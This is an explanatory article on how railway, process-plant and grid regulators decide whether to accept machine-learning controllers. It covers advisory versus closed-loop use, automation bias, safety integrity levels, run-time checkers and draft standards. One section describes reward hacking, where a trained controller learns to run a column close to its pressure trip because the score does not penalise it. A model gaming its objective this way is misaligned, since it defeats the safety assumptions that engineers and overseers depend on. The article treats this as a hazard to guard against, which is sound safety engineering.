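# How critical-infrastructure regulators decide to accept learned controllers in operation

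## Learned controllers and the bodies that can permit or stop them

A learned controller is a control system whose decision rule comes from training, on recorded data or in a simulator, instead of from instructions that engineers wrote. Companies have begun to put such systems on equipment where a mistake can injure people or cut off an essential service. Trains, power networks, refineries and chemical plants all had safety law and regulators long before machine learning, and much of that law does not mention it. *Artificial intelligence* (2023), a position paper from the French rail safety authority, EPSF, reported that neither the French interoperability specifications nor the national rules contained any requirement on machine learning. Companies and regulators therefore have to apply rules written for other machines to learned controllers, and someone other than the regulator often makes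 the final decision.

### One column, three controllers

A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Steam heats the bottom, vapour rises, the lighter component condenses at the top, and some of that condensed liquid runs back down the column to improve the separation. Two valves largely control the process, one by admitting steam and the other by setting how much liquid returns. Opening both makes the product purer but raises the energy bill. Too much steam can also raise the pressure beyond what the vessel can withstand.

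An engineer could run the steam valve with a hand-written rule that closes it by five per cent if the temperature halfway up the column exceeds 95 °C. Anyone can read the rule and work out what it will do.

Most plants use a conventional feedback controller instead. It takes the error *e*, the gap between the temperature the operator wants and the temperature the sensor reads, and computes a valve position *u*:

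*u* = *K*₁*e* + *K*₂∫*e* d*t* + *K*₃ d*e*/d*t*

The first term responds to the present error, the second to the accumulated error, and the third to how fast the error is changing. Engineers choose the three constants, sometimes by trial on the plant. A bad choice makes the temperature swing instead of settling. But there are only three numbers, each has a known meaning, and an engineer can use control theory to calculate which values are stable for an approximate model of the column.

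Now suppose a trained model does the job. It takes thirty sensor readings *x* and returns both valve positions at once, (*v*₁, *v*₂) = *f*(*x*; *θ*), where *θ* stands for the model's several thousand numerical parameters. Training sets these parameters. No engineer picks them individually, and few have a meaning that an engineer could look up. In reinforcement learning, one common training method, a program tries valve movements on a simulated column, scores the results (high for pure product, low for wasted steam) and shifts the parameters towards whatever scored better, over a great many runs. ENEOS Materials, a Japanese chemical company, has run a real column with a controller of this kind.

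A trained controller is harder for a regulator to check than one that follows hand-written rules. EPSF says that under the older method of checking, the result will match expectations if engineers have written a complete set of rules and coded them correctly, and the machine executes them correctly. An inspector can examine each of those conditions. A trained model's code can be correct and run exactly as specified, and the valve position can still be wrong, because it depends on parameter values set by training. The evidence must therefore show whether the data or simulator represented the conditions the column will meet, and whether training arrived at good values.

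EPSF admits that it has no expertise in machine learning, and its paper is not binding. But its argument also applies to the column, because it doesn't depend on anything specific to railways. The contrast between trained models and conventional controllers is a little too sharp, since engineers seldom write a complete set of rules for a complicated plant, and they can also set the three constants of a feedback controller wrongly. The practical disadvantage of a trained model is that an engineer who finds a wrong output usually cannot trace it to a line of code or a constant and correct that without changing anything else.

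### Hazard, risk and the grading of safety functions

Safety law in all these industries shares a small vocabulary, which the European rail rules define most clearly. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which sets out a common method for assessing risk on the railway, defines a hazard as "a condition that could lead to an accident". It defines risk as the frequency of harmful accidents and incidents combined with the severity of the harm. Excess pressure in the distillation column is a hazard, and the risk is the expected frequency of a rupture combined with the number of people it would hurt.

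A safety function is one whose failure could directly lead to an accident, or whose job is to prevent one. On the column it might be a pressure trip, made up of a sensor, a small logic unit and a valve that shuts off the steam when the pressure crosses a limit. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* distinguishes between requirements for what such a function must do (cut the steam at a stated pressure) and for how likely it must be to do so satisfactorily.

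Engineers express the second requirement as a safety integrity level, or SIL, on a scale from 1 to 4. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, gives each level a band of permitted failure rates. It uses one set of bands for functions needed only in an emergency, which may go unused for years, and another for functions that run continuously.

| SIL | Function that acts only on rare demand: probability of failure per demand | Function in frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
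|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The required level depends on the risk that would remain without the function. Suppose the column would rupture about once in ten years without the trip, and the company can tolerate one rupture in 5,000 years. The trip must then cut the frequency by a factor of 500, so it may fail on at most one demand in 500, which falls in the band for SIL 2. European rail law can be much stricter. According to EPSF, where a failure could plausibly and directly cause a catastrophic accident, the harmonised design target is a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour, or about one failure in 114,000 years of continuous running.

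The scheme is awkward to apply to trained models for two reasons. First, a SIL applies to a whole function, from sensor to valve, so "SIL 2 software" and "SIL 2 neural network" both misuse the term. Second, the failure rates in the table suit hardware best, where parts wear out at random and a second sensor can cover for the first. The rail regulation uses the term "systematic failure" for a failure that recurs "under some particular combination of inputs" or conditions. A wrong output from a trained model with fixed parameters is a systematic failure, because the same readings will produce the same error each time, even in a second copy of the model. IEC 61508 also sets requirements for systematic faults, and a function must meet both these and the failure-rate requirements to achieve its SIL.

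The duty holder is the company legally responsible for operating safely. It may be a train operator, a track manager, the operator of a chemical site, or the owner or operator of part of a grid. A company usually gathers its evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and an independent assessor checks the argument. ERA's *Assessment body*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, allows this assessor to be an "external or internal" person or organisation if it is independent and competent. ORR's *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2024), guidance from the British rail regulator, confirms that a company may use an in-house service that meets the legal criteria.

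### Three kinds of regulation

Railways come closest to what most people imagine by regulatory approval. *Directive (EU) 2016/797 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) requires the national safety authority to authorise trackside signalling, power supply and track before they enter service. Vehicles also need authorisation, from the EU agency or, if they will stay within one country and the applicant prefers it, from the national authority. A learned component is not authorised separately. EPSF states explicitly that the decision covers the entire vehicle or fixed installation that contains the trained model.

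The authority that signs has not usually tested the equipment itself. The directive requires it to verify the "completeness, relevance and consistency" of the applicant's file, and for vehicles the authority can request tests on the network if it has justified doubts. Much of the technical judgement comes earlier, from the company that wants the change (the "proposer") and from its assessor. In Britain, which kept the EU method after leaving the Union, ORR says the proposer decides whether a safety-related change is significant enough to need the full risk process, based on factors such as novelty, complexity and the credible worst case. The assessor then examines how the proposer applied that process but cannot question the decision about significance, although ORR may check how the company reached it.

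An EU authority can refuse authorisation, giving reasons, and the applicant can ask for a review and then appeal. A vehicle authorisation states the area of use and any conditions or restrictions. Once trains are running, the chapter *National Safety Authorities* of the EU's railway safety directive lets the authority restrict or suspend operations immediately if it identifies a serious safety risk. Permanently withdrawing a vehicle's authorisation is harder. *Directive (EU) 2016/797 of the European Parliament and of the Council* allows the issuing body to revoke it if the vehicle is proved to have failed an essential requirement when it was authorised. A trained model that was accurate at that time but became less accurate as the signals along the line changed would not clearly be grounds for revocation, and the authority would have to rely on its power to suspend operations.

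Process plants in Britain work under goal-setting law, which sets the result a company must achieve and lets the company choose how to achieve it. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the law, says it therefore applies to any technology a company uses, including AI. The law's central principle is that those who create a risk are best placed to control it. A company that wants a trained model to set the valves on its column must therefore assess the risk and reduce it so far as is reasonably practicable, and the company itself decides whether to switch the model on.

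Operators of sites with large quantities of dangerous substances have heavier duties. As HSE's *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)* explains, the operator of an "upper tier" site must write a safety report that describes the possible major accidents, how probable they are or what conditions might cause them, and the measures against them. The operator must review the report if a change to the plant or how it is run may affect the risk. The regulator, which on most sites is HSE together with an environmental agency, examines the report. Under Regulation 22 of *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (2015), it then either tells the operator its conclusions or, if necessary, prohibits operation of all or part of the site. It must prohibit operation if the operator's measures are seriously deficient, and may do so if the operator has not sent required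 information on time.

Neither course is an approval, but the operator may still have to wait. HSE Blog's *COMAH Safety Report*, which comes from a trade site and not the regulator, interprets the regulations as barring an operator from building, starting or significantly modifying an upper-tier site until it has those conclusions. The operator is the first to judge whether a new controller on one column is a significant modification.

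HSE had to ask its own staff and run a survey to learn how companies were using AI, which shows how little of this use it reviews beforehand. If it approved controllers one at a time, it would already have a file on each. *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) collected 247 examples across 14 sectors, including uses in equipment and process control. The survey was anonymous and run mostly through LinkedIn. Respondents chose themselves, so the count cannot show how common any use is.

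North American grid operators are regulated under a third arrangement. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a not-for-profit body, writes mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage network. In the United States, these standards become binding only after a federal agency, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, approves them. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, which NERC filed with the US Department of Energy in April 2024, deals mostly with the possible benefits of AI. It also reports that more than 1,800 registered companies and other entities keep evidence of compliance with over 100 standards, and that NERC and six regional bodies review this evidence in full or by sampling.

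The standards set requirements for planning and operating the network. As NERC describes the scheme, no body approves particular control-room software, so a grid operator that wants a trained model to adjust voltages decides for itself, without applying for permission, and is responsible for the result. NERC and the regional bodies can require the operator to produce evidence, order it to correct a breach and penalise it. Local distribution networks fall outside the federal definition of the bulk power system, so these standards may not cover a learned controller on a neighbourhood network.

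### What "accepted" means

In rail law, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* defines "safety acceptance" as a status that the proposer gives to its own change, based on the assessor's report. Authorisation by the public authority is a separate step. Under British law on offshore oil and gas installations, by contrast, a current safety case is one that the competent authority has accepted. British onshore chemical sites have no equivalent step, and grid control rooms have neither acceptance nor authorisation.

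Saying that a regulator has "accepted" a learned controller can therefore mean very different things. On a railway, it may mean that an authority found the file for a whole train complete and consistent. At a chemical works, it may mean only that the operator switched the controller on and no inspector has since prohibited it. On the grid, auditors may have found a company compliant without knowing that it used the controller.

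## The line between advising and acting

Before an authority approves a learned controller or a company switches it on, somebody has to decide how to connect it. In advisory mode, the system recommends an action and a person decides whether to carry it out. In closed loop, the system's output goes straight to the equipment without a person approving each action. The same trained model can be used in either mode. On a distillation column, for example, it could display "steam valve to 43 per cent" on a control-room screen or move the valve itself.

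Whether a model is classed as advising or acting affects how much evidence a company needs. If the model acts on a safety function, EPSF wants a maximum probability for each wrong output that could lead to a hazard. If it only informs a person, EPSF asks at least for its expected (not guaranteed) accuracy and its scope of use, meaning the stated conditions under which the company may use it. A company can therefore save a lot of work by presenting its system as advice, and the company writes the first description of the system. On French railways, an assessor and then EPSF examine that description, while on the North American grid nobody checks it in advance.

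### Two official tests

EPSF treats a model as directly involved in the safety function unless a person systematically gets the chance to judge its output critically. This applies even when the model makes no decision itself, such as when a conventional program already shown to be safe makes the decision using information from the model.

In one of EPSF's examples, a trained classifier labels what a train's camera sees, and fixed rules act on the label. The train makes an emergency stop for a human, an animal, a tree or a rock. It accelerates to the maximum permitted speed for smoke, because a fire beside the track could spread to a train that stopped next to it. If the classifier labelled a person as smoke, the train would speed up towards that person even though the conventional code had worked as written.

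EPSF separates models that supply information from models that take the safety decision alone, and leaves the second kind for later study. A learned controller that chooses valve positions or braking commands clearly counts as acting under this test, but EPSF has not worked out the conditions for authorising one. *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, a paper by Boucault, Bahloul and other EPSF staff, uses the same two categories and also deals only with perception.

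In a November 2024 white paper, NERC draws the line differently, distinguishing three modes of operation: active control, co-pilot and decision support. A system counts as active control even if a human gives final approval. NERC also aims for the operator to have the final say. A system can meet that aim and still be in active control, because a person can have the authority to refuse an action that software has worked out completely. The white paper is not a reliability standard, so a grid company can use a different label without violating one.

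### Three hard cases

A grid operator has to match generation to demand continuously. It forecasts demand, and dispatch software uses the forecast to send each power station instructions on how much to produce. Suppose a trained model forecasts 60,000 megawatts for the next hour, and the software schedules exactly that amount without anyone reviewing the forecast first. If demand turns out to be 62,000 megawatts, the instructions will have been 2,000 megawatts too low.

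*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes machine learning as a source of better forecasts and of recommendations that help control-room staff decide faster. That is an advisory role when a person reads the forecast. By EPSF's reasoning, though, a forecast that goes directly into automatic dispatch is part of an automatic decision, even if the dispatch software is conventional. NERC's modes are harder to apply to such a forecast, because they seem to describe how a system works with an operator, and an operator may never see this one.

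EPSF's answer is better here, but it needs a limit, because almost every automatic function in a plant or on a grid relies on some estimate, and a company could not treat them all as safety decisions. EPSF's acting category covers only safety functions. Grid operators keep generation in reserve partly to cover forecast errors, so the missing 2,000 megawatts would threaten the network only if the reserve could not cover them.

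A control-room operator who confirms every suggestion within seconds is a harder case for EPSF. Under NERC's classification, the system is still in active control, even though a person gives final approval. Under EPSF's classification, the system is advisory because a person formally makes the decision. But EPSF assumes that this person has independent means of judging the information and enough time to use them. Otherwise, in practice the system is not advisory. At ENEOS Materials, staff entered the learned controller's values by hand for a period. Manual entry adds a check only if staff assess the values before typing them.

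The third case is a warning system that fails to give a warning. EPSF holds that a person cannot critically judge information that should have arrived but did not. EPSF's own example of advice is a system that analyses rails for cracks and suggests maintenance. Suppose it surveys a line with 40 cracks, finds 38 and raises 60 false alarms. Inspectors can visit the 98 places it flagged and dismiss the false alarms, but the system gives them no reason to check the places where it missed the other two cracks.

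So a system whose false alarms are checked by a person can still be, in effect, automatic when it misses a defect. EPSF's lighter demand for advisory systems does not account for this. An expected accuracy may be enough when a person can catch the error, but the two missed cracks have the same consequences as having no inspector. The miss rate should get the stricter treatment that EPSF reserves for models that act, unless the company keeps some other inspection that does not depend on the model. *UK examines AI in workplace safety*, HSE Review's trade-press account of HSE's survey of industry, lists systems that fail to alert operators among the risks that respondents named.

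### The argument for advice

The usual case for keeping a person in between is that two parties must now fail before anything goes wrong. Let *p* be the probability that a recommendation is dangerously wrong, and *m* the probability that the person carries out a wrong recommendation anyway. The probability of a dangerous action is then

*p* × *m*

If one in 1,000 of a controller's recommendations is dangerous and the person reviewing them lets through one in ten of those, one recommendation in 10,000 leads to a dangerous action, a tenth of the rate without review.

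The weak point is *m*, which applies only when the model is wrong, so an operator's general record is a poor guide to it. An operator who approves everything from a model that is right 999 times in 1,000 will also be right 999 times in 1,000, but will have an *m* of 1. For *m* to be small, the operator needs information that does not come from the model, time to use it, and enough attention to notice that something is wrong.

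### Independent information

If the temperature sensor halfway up the column has drifted and reads three degrees low, the model recommends more steam. The operator sees the low temperature on the screen and agrees, but has checked the recommendation against the same faulty reading that produced it. A pressure gauge or a laboratory sample of the product could reveal the mistake. EPSF asks for this kind of independent check when it says that operators need other means to confirm or reject the model's analysis.

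People who can check a machine's advice do not always do so. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The gauges were always accurate and visible. Students with the aid missed about 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, compared with about 3 per cent for students without an aid. They also followed the aid's recommendation about 65 per cent of the time when the gauges contradicted it. This tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself is called automation bias.

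EPSF assumes that a person cannot correct an omission such as the silent warning. That is too pessimistic for an operator with live gauges in view, since the students in the experiment still caught more than half of the omissions. The assumption is about right for the cracked rail, which nobody is watching. But the aid made people much worse at catching events they would have noticed without it, and a company that counts the operator as a backup would normally assume unaided performance.

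Professionals have more training and more at stake than students in a laboratory, and they do better, but wrong advice still misleads them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast X-rays with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, and made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. The least experienced rated 80 and 20 per cent correctly. All of them could see the full image. No plant operator would accept advice that was wrong 30 per cent of the time, so these percentages do not transfer to a control room, but rarer errors, if anything, give people less reason to keep checking.

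### Time

EPSF distinguishes investigators, who can take weeks over an accident and call in outside experts, from an operator on shift, who must judge the output quickly. Boucault and colleagues add that when time is short, one person or a small team has only their own skills and the tools at hand.

Simple arithmetic can show, without a study of how operators work, that they lack the time for real review. A model that recommends a new valve position every minute makes 720 recommendations in a twelve-hour shift. If a proper check takes two minutes, an operator would need 24 hours to check them all. The company has to accept cursory approval, check only a sample, or slow the model down. A recommendation about next week's maintenance doesn't raise this problem, because the operator has time to review it.

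Operators may also want advice because they are short of time. In a plant upset, dozens of alarms may arrive together, and an unaided operator has to work out which ones matter. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment, published by Hsieh and colleagues in 2012, with 32 graduate students whose backgrounds resembled those of new nuclear plant operators. A support system that helped them identify the right procedure for an abnormal event cut both errors and decision time by 25 per cent and raised decision accuracy by 18 per cent. Participants also reported a lower mental workload.

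These are good results for advisory mode, and they don't conflict with the findings on automation bias. A support system that is usually right can reduce its users' total errors and still make them more likely to make mistakes on the few occasions when it is wrong. A regulator who cares about everyday performance would look at Hsieh's totals, but one who worries about a rare catastrophe needs *m*, which the totals don't provide.

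### Attention

Abbas and colleagues tested 47 participants in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. Participants dealt with process upsets, some with an AI system that detected anomalies and recommended procedures and specific settings, and some without it. The system combined reinforcement learning with a diagram of causes and decisions built from expert knowledge. The team recorded response times, accuracy, eye movements, heart rate and questionnaire answers.

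The supported group performed significantly better and had a lower workload. The effect on situational awareness, a person's grasp of what the plant is doing and will do next, is less clear. According to the abstract, it increased, but the introduction includes a warning about "a potential for reduced situational awareness" and over-reliance on the system. The team used two established measures, participants' ratings of their own awareness and a test with questions about the situation, and these need not agree. An operator can feel well informed because a screen offers a clear recommendation, yet still be slow to answer a question about how the pressure is changing. The safest reading is that the support helped with the upsets in the experiment, but its effect on awareness remains open.

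Human-factors researchers call the underlying worry the out-of-the-loop problem. A person who no longer works out each action gradually loses track of the process, and has to catch up when something goes wrong. A short simulation can miss this, because people may stop checking only after months of reliable advice. HSE Review reports that respondents to HSE's survey raised both parts of the problem, reduced attention from over-reliance and loss of skill as AI takes over tasks, but these are opinions rather than measurements.

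Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed and interviewed 666 people and found that frequent users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking. Gerlich examined whether cognitive offloading, the habit of leaving mental work to a tool, linked the two. The finding is a correlation, so people who think less critically may simply use the tools more. It also comes from the general public, and someone who asks a chatbot for help with an essay is in a very different position from a trained operator at a console.

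HSE has started a project called ThinkSHARP to study offloading in the industries it regulates. A contract notice from December 2025 describes the outside partner HSE needed for research, training and contact with industry (*ThinkSHARP*, 2025). In March 2026, HSE invited engineers and safety professionals in critical infrastructure and process industries to complete an anonymous ten-minute survey, with the option of a later interview (HSE, 2026). Emlyn Square ran the survey for HSE, and the UK government's AI Security Institute paid for the project through its Challenge Fund. HSE lists ThinkSHARP among its work for 2026/27 and has not published results.

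The survey will probably reveal more about people who use AI tools to analyse problems and write safety cases than about operators who approve valve movements. It also relies on self-reports, and people who have stopped catching a tool's errors are unlikely to know how many they miss, so estimating *m* would require an experiment.

EPSF's remedies for inattention are training in how the model works and where it fails, tools that help a person interpret the output, and regular reminders that the system is fallible. It leaves open what training would be enough. The radiologists' results give some reason to doubt this remedy, since accuracy fell by 36 percentage points even among the best of them, despite their long experience of the task.

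### When approval is worse than automatic control

Adding human approval can make a system more dangerous if the company relies on it instead of making the controller more reliable. Suppose a closed-loop system must produce no more than one dangerous output in 10,000, and the company can show only one in 1,000. It adds an approval button, assumes that operators will catch nine dangerous outputs in ten, and calculates that it meets the target. If operators instead approve two out of three, one recommendation in 1,500 leads to a dangerous action. That is nearly seven times the rate allowed for the closed-loop system.

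In a well-bounded automatic controller on the column, by contrast, engineers let the model move the steam valve only between 35 and 50 per cent open, and by no more than one percentage point a minute. If a sensor reading leaves the range that the training covered, a conventional controller takes over. A wrong output can waste steam or spoil a batch, but engineers have chosen the limits so that it cannot overpressure the vessel. An advisory system without limits could recommend opening the valve to 90 per cent, and a tired operator could approve it in two seconds.

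The comparison is slightly unfair, because a company could put the same limits on the advisory system. If the limits and evidence are the same, a person who sometimes catches an error can only help, apart from the delay and the chance of rejecting good advice. The objection is strongest against companies that loosen the limits or accept weaker evidence because a person is present, which EPSF's lower requirements for advisory systems allow them to do.

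Approval also tends to fail when the operator is busiest. Abbas and colleagues propose an extended system that uses plant data and operator actions to predict whether a person will manage an upset. In their tests, the prediction was 95.8 per cent accurate. If the system detected a heavy workload or a high probability of human failure, it would step in and could request approval to automate the recovery. That request would require careful judgement from an operator the system had just classed as overloaded or likely to fail. Automatic recovery within fixed limits would be easier to defend in that situation.

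Limits work only if engineers know beforehand where safe operation ends. This is feasible for steam and pressure on a familiar column, but much harder during a start-up or after damage, when the right action may lie outside the normal range. A person can also know things that no sensor measures, such as a smell of solvent or what a colleague beside the pump reports by phone. People are most useful for checking unusual decisions that allow time for thought, and least useful for checking hundreds of routine valve movements in a shift.

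A company that wants to count human approval as a safeguard could measure how well it works. On a training simulator, it could mix known wrong recommendations into a normal shift, rarely enough that operators do not come to expect them, and count how many they accept. If operators accept 40 out of 100, their review reduces the risk from wrong recommendations by a factor of 2.5, and the company should claim no more than that in its safety case.

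## Keeping the learned controller outside the safety function

Operators let through too many wrong recommendations for a safety argument to rely on their review alone, so a company that wants to run a learned controller in closed loop needs another basis for its argument. The most common approach is to keep the controller out of the safety function. The controller optimises the process, for instance by saving steam, and separate conventional equipment prevents accidents. The company can then argue that this equipment will keep the plant safe even if the controller chooses the worst possible valve position.

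Keeping the learned controller outside the safety function makes an inspector's job much easier, because any competent engineer can check a pressure trip. The safety argument still depends on the controller, because the controller affects how often the protection has to act, and a fault that corrupts the controller's inputs may also disable the protection.

### The layers around a column

Engineers protect a process plant in layers, so that each one can stop an accident if the earlier ones fail. Suppose the distillation column normally runs at 5 bar and its condenser loses cooling water. Vapour stops condensing, and the pressure rises.

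The controller responds first. If its training included cooling failures, it will probably cut the steam. Otherwise, it may respond to the falling flow of product by adding steam, which makes things worse.

Conventional code checks the model's command before it reaches the valve. Under the limits in the earlier example, the model can't open the steam valve beyond 50 per cent or move it by more than one percentage point a minute. It also can't close the valve below 35 per cent, and a valve open that far may let in too much steam for a column without cooling. Limits that engineers chose for normal running can prevent the right response to an emergency.

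An alarm sounds at 7 bar, and the operator can shut the steam valve by hand. The company should count on this only if the operator has enough time and the alarm does not depend on the equipment that has failed.

The pressure trip follows a single rule, closing the valve if the pressure exceeds 8 bar. It is part of the plant's safety instrumented system. ISA (2024), in slides from an automation industry event, describes this as the process industry's term for safety systems built from sensors, controllers and actuated devices. The learned controller uses none of the trip's equipment.

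If that fails too, a spring-loaded relief valve opens at 10 bar and vents vapour to a flare. It needs no electricity or software. But engineers must size it for a worst case, and a learned controller that pushes more material through the column than before can make the existing valve too small.

Only the controller contains anything learned. IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems, allows a company to run a control system that doesn't meet the standard, provided it is separate and independent enough not to compromise the safety system. This provision applies whether engineers wrote the controller's decision rule or a training program produced it. It is also not new, since the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2026) still sells the 2016 text with a 2017 amendment as the current main part of the standard. Most plants already rely on this separation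 for their conventional controllers, so a company can add a learned one without asking anyone to accept a new kind of safety argument.

### How a better controller can cause more accidents

A demand is an occasion on which the protection has to act. If demands arrive *D* times a year and the protection fails on a fraction *P* of them, the accident rate is

accidents per year = *D* × *P*

In a hypothetical plant, the safety instrumented system is the last layer of protection. Demands on it average 0.1 a year and it fails on 1 in 200, so the accident rate is 0.0005 a year, or one every 2,000 years. The company then installs a learned controller that runs the plant closer to its limits to make more product, and demands rise to one a year. The accident rate rises tenfold to 0.005 a year, although nobody has changed the protection.

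| Case | Demands per year | Protection fails on | Accidents per year | Average interval between accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old controller | 0.1 | 1 in 200 | 0.0005 | 2,000 years |
| Learned controller, closer to the limits | 1 | 1 in 200 | 0.005 | 200 years |
| The same, with better protection | 1 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.0005 | 2,000 years |
| Learned controller, steadier than the old one | 0.02 | 1 in 200 | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |

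To get back to the old accident rate by improving the protection, the company would have to raise the protection from SIL 2 to SIL 3, which usually means more sensors, valves and testing. It would be cheaper to keep the controller further from the limits and give up some of the extra product. As the last row shows, a learned controller that holds the pressure steadier makes the plant safer, so a company that refuses one on principle may be keeping the more dangerous option.

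Training can easily push a controller towards the limits. If the score rewards pure product and low steam use but doesn't penalise coming close to a trip, the highest score may lie at 7.9 bar. The main international guidance on AI in safety systems is ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report describes this problem as reward hacking, in which a system finds a solution that scores better but violates assumptions about the real situation. Here the broken assumption would be the demand rate in the company's safety calculation.

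The higher risk will not show up in the plant's own record for a long time. At one demand a year and one failure in 200 demands, the trip will probably work every time for decades, and staff may take each success as proof that the protection is good. The number of trips is a better warning sign. If the calculation assumed one trip in ten years and the plant has had three in its first year with the new controller, the company has good reason to go back to the old controller.

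Under IEC 61511, a company may not assume at the outset that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or about once in eleven years. So 0.1 demands a year is close to the lowest figure the company may claim for control failures, however well the trained model did in simulation. The rule does not protect against a controller that turns out to fail much more often than that, so the company has to find this out for itself.

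### How a run-time checker works

A company can reduce demands on the safety function by checking each action before it reaches the equipment. A run-time checker is a program, usually a conventional one, that compares every proposed action with a rule and accepts it, changes it or hands control to something else. On the column, it might run once a second. It reads the current pressure and temperature, predicts how the pressure would respond to the valve position the model proposes, and lets the command through only if the predicted response is acceptable.

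The simplest rule is a fixed range for the valve, such as 35 to 50 per cent. TR 5469 gives two reasons why this is often not enough. If the range is narrow, the learned controller behaves like the limiter, and the company gains nothing from training it. A fixed range also suits equipment that responds at once, but a column responds with a delay. Hot liquid keeps boiling after the steam valve closes, so a valve position that is harmless at 5 bar may be dangerous when the pressure is 6.4 bar and rising.

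Control engineers have a better rule for such cases, called a barrier function. It limits how fast the plant may approach a boundary, and the limit tightens as the boundary gets nearer. Suppose the checker must keep the pressure *p* below 6.5 bar, so that neither the alarm nor the trip is needed. It accepts an action only if its model of the column predicts

d*p*/d*t* ≤ *α*(6.5 − *p*)

where *α* is a constant that engineers choose, here 0.1 per minute. At 5 bar the pressure may rise by up to 0.15 bar a minute. At 6.3 bar it may rise by only 0.02. If the learned controller proposes a steam valve position that would raise the pressure by 0.1 bar a minute, the checker accepts it at 5 bar. At 6.3 bar it rejects the proposal and substitutes the widest valve opening that keeps the predicted rise within 0.02.

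As long as the condition holds, the remaining gap can shrink only exponentially:

6.5 − *p*(*t*) ≥ (6.5 − *p*(0)) e^(−*αt*)

Starting from 5 bar, the pressure can be at most 5.95 bar after ten minutes, and it never reaches 6.5 bar. This holds for every possible output of the trained model, which is a much stronger result than testing could give. This requires the checker's own model to predict the pressure accurately enough, and some permitted valve position must always satisfy the condition. If the cooling water fails, there may be no such position between 35 and 50 per cent.

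The checker then needs a back-up to hand control to, which TR 5469 describes as a safe but less efficient alternative controller, or simply a switch-off. The handover must come early enough for the back-up to work. If the column needs four minutes to lose pressure after the steam stops, a checker that waits until the last minute will act too late.

Some checkers look at the inputs instead of the outputs and hand over control when the plant enters conditions that the training did not cover. Checking each sensor against its own range is a poor test of this, because a temperature of 95 °C and a pressure of 5 bar may each be common in the training data without ever occurring together. With thirty sensors, most combinations are missing. Statistical detectors can pick up some of these gaps, but some detectors are themselves trained models. TR 5469 states that a company using a trained detector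 has to justify how independent it is of the model it monitors.

A company also has to decide whether to claim credit for the checker. If it tells the regulator that the checker alone cuts accidents by a factor of 100, the checker becomes a safety function and needs a safety integrity level (SIL), which requires separate hardware and disciplined development. If the company claims no credit, the checker can run on the ordinary control computer and may still reduce trips, but the safety argument has to work without it. Claiming no credit is usually wiser, because the checker often reads the same sensors as the controller and may share its computer.

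### What the standards permit

The standards treat learned software inside a safety function very differently from learned software outside it. For software inside, the 2010 edition of the generic standard IEC 61508 lists AI as "not recommended" above SIL 1 and is neutral at SIL 1, according to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices. The entry in the standard is narrower than this summary suggests, since it concerns AI used to correct faults and was not written with neural networks that control valves in mind. A company may still use a technique that is "not recommended" if it explains why and the assessor agrees, though few would choose to begin a safety assessment that way.

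A third edition is close. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) records that voting on the general part closed on 13 November 2026, and lists a clarification about AI in its scope among the main changes. Voting on the software part closed the same day, though IEC does not mention AI in that part's list of changes. The new edition sorts software into technology classes, an idea that TR 5469 also uses:

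- Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review fully under existing safety standards.
- Class II covers AI for which existing standards are not sufficient, but engineers can identify extra methods that close the gap.
- Class III covers AI for which no known set of methods is enough.

BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* gives a draft scope for the general part in which the standard applies directly to class I software, applies to class II only together with ISO/IEC TS 22440, and does not apply to class III. The draft scope of the software part, as BSI put it out for comment, names all three classes in one sentence and could mean that the standard covers them all. If the final text keeps both versions, a company and its assessor could reasonably disagree about whether the standard covers a deep neural network, which TR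 5469 places in class II or III.

TS 22440 is not finished either. It will turn the advice in TR 5469 into requirements, and BSI describes the series as a guide for developers of safety-related systems with AI in their safety functions. The part with worked examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The route for class II software therefore relies on a document that companies can't apply until the series is published.

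The railway software standard, EN 50716, includes artificial intelligence and machine learning in its table of design techniques. The table makes no recommendation for or against them in software with no safety integrity level (SIL), and is more restrictive for software with one. In April 2026 the European standards body CENELEC circulated a draft amendment, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*. It adds no technical requirements but explains that the table covers functions that run in service, so engineers may use AI tools to draft code or tests under the standard's separate rules for tools.

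CENELEC's drafters are frank about why they did not relax the table. They name four problems and are not confident that any technique, existing or in development, can solve them:

- The training data must be complete enough that an unrepresented situation is sufficiently unlikely.
- Engineers cannot analyse the structure of the trained software, so they don't know how much of it their tests have covered.
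- They also have to establish that the model has learned the intended function and not some other one that fits the same data.
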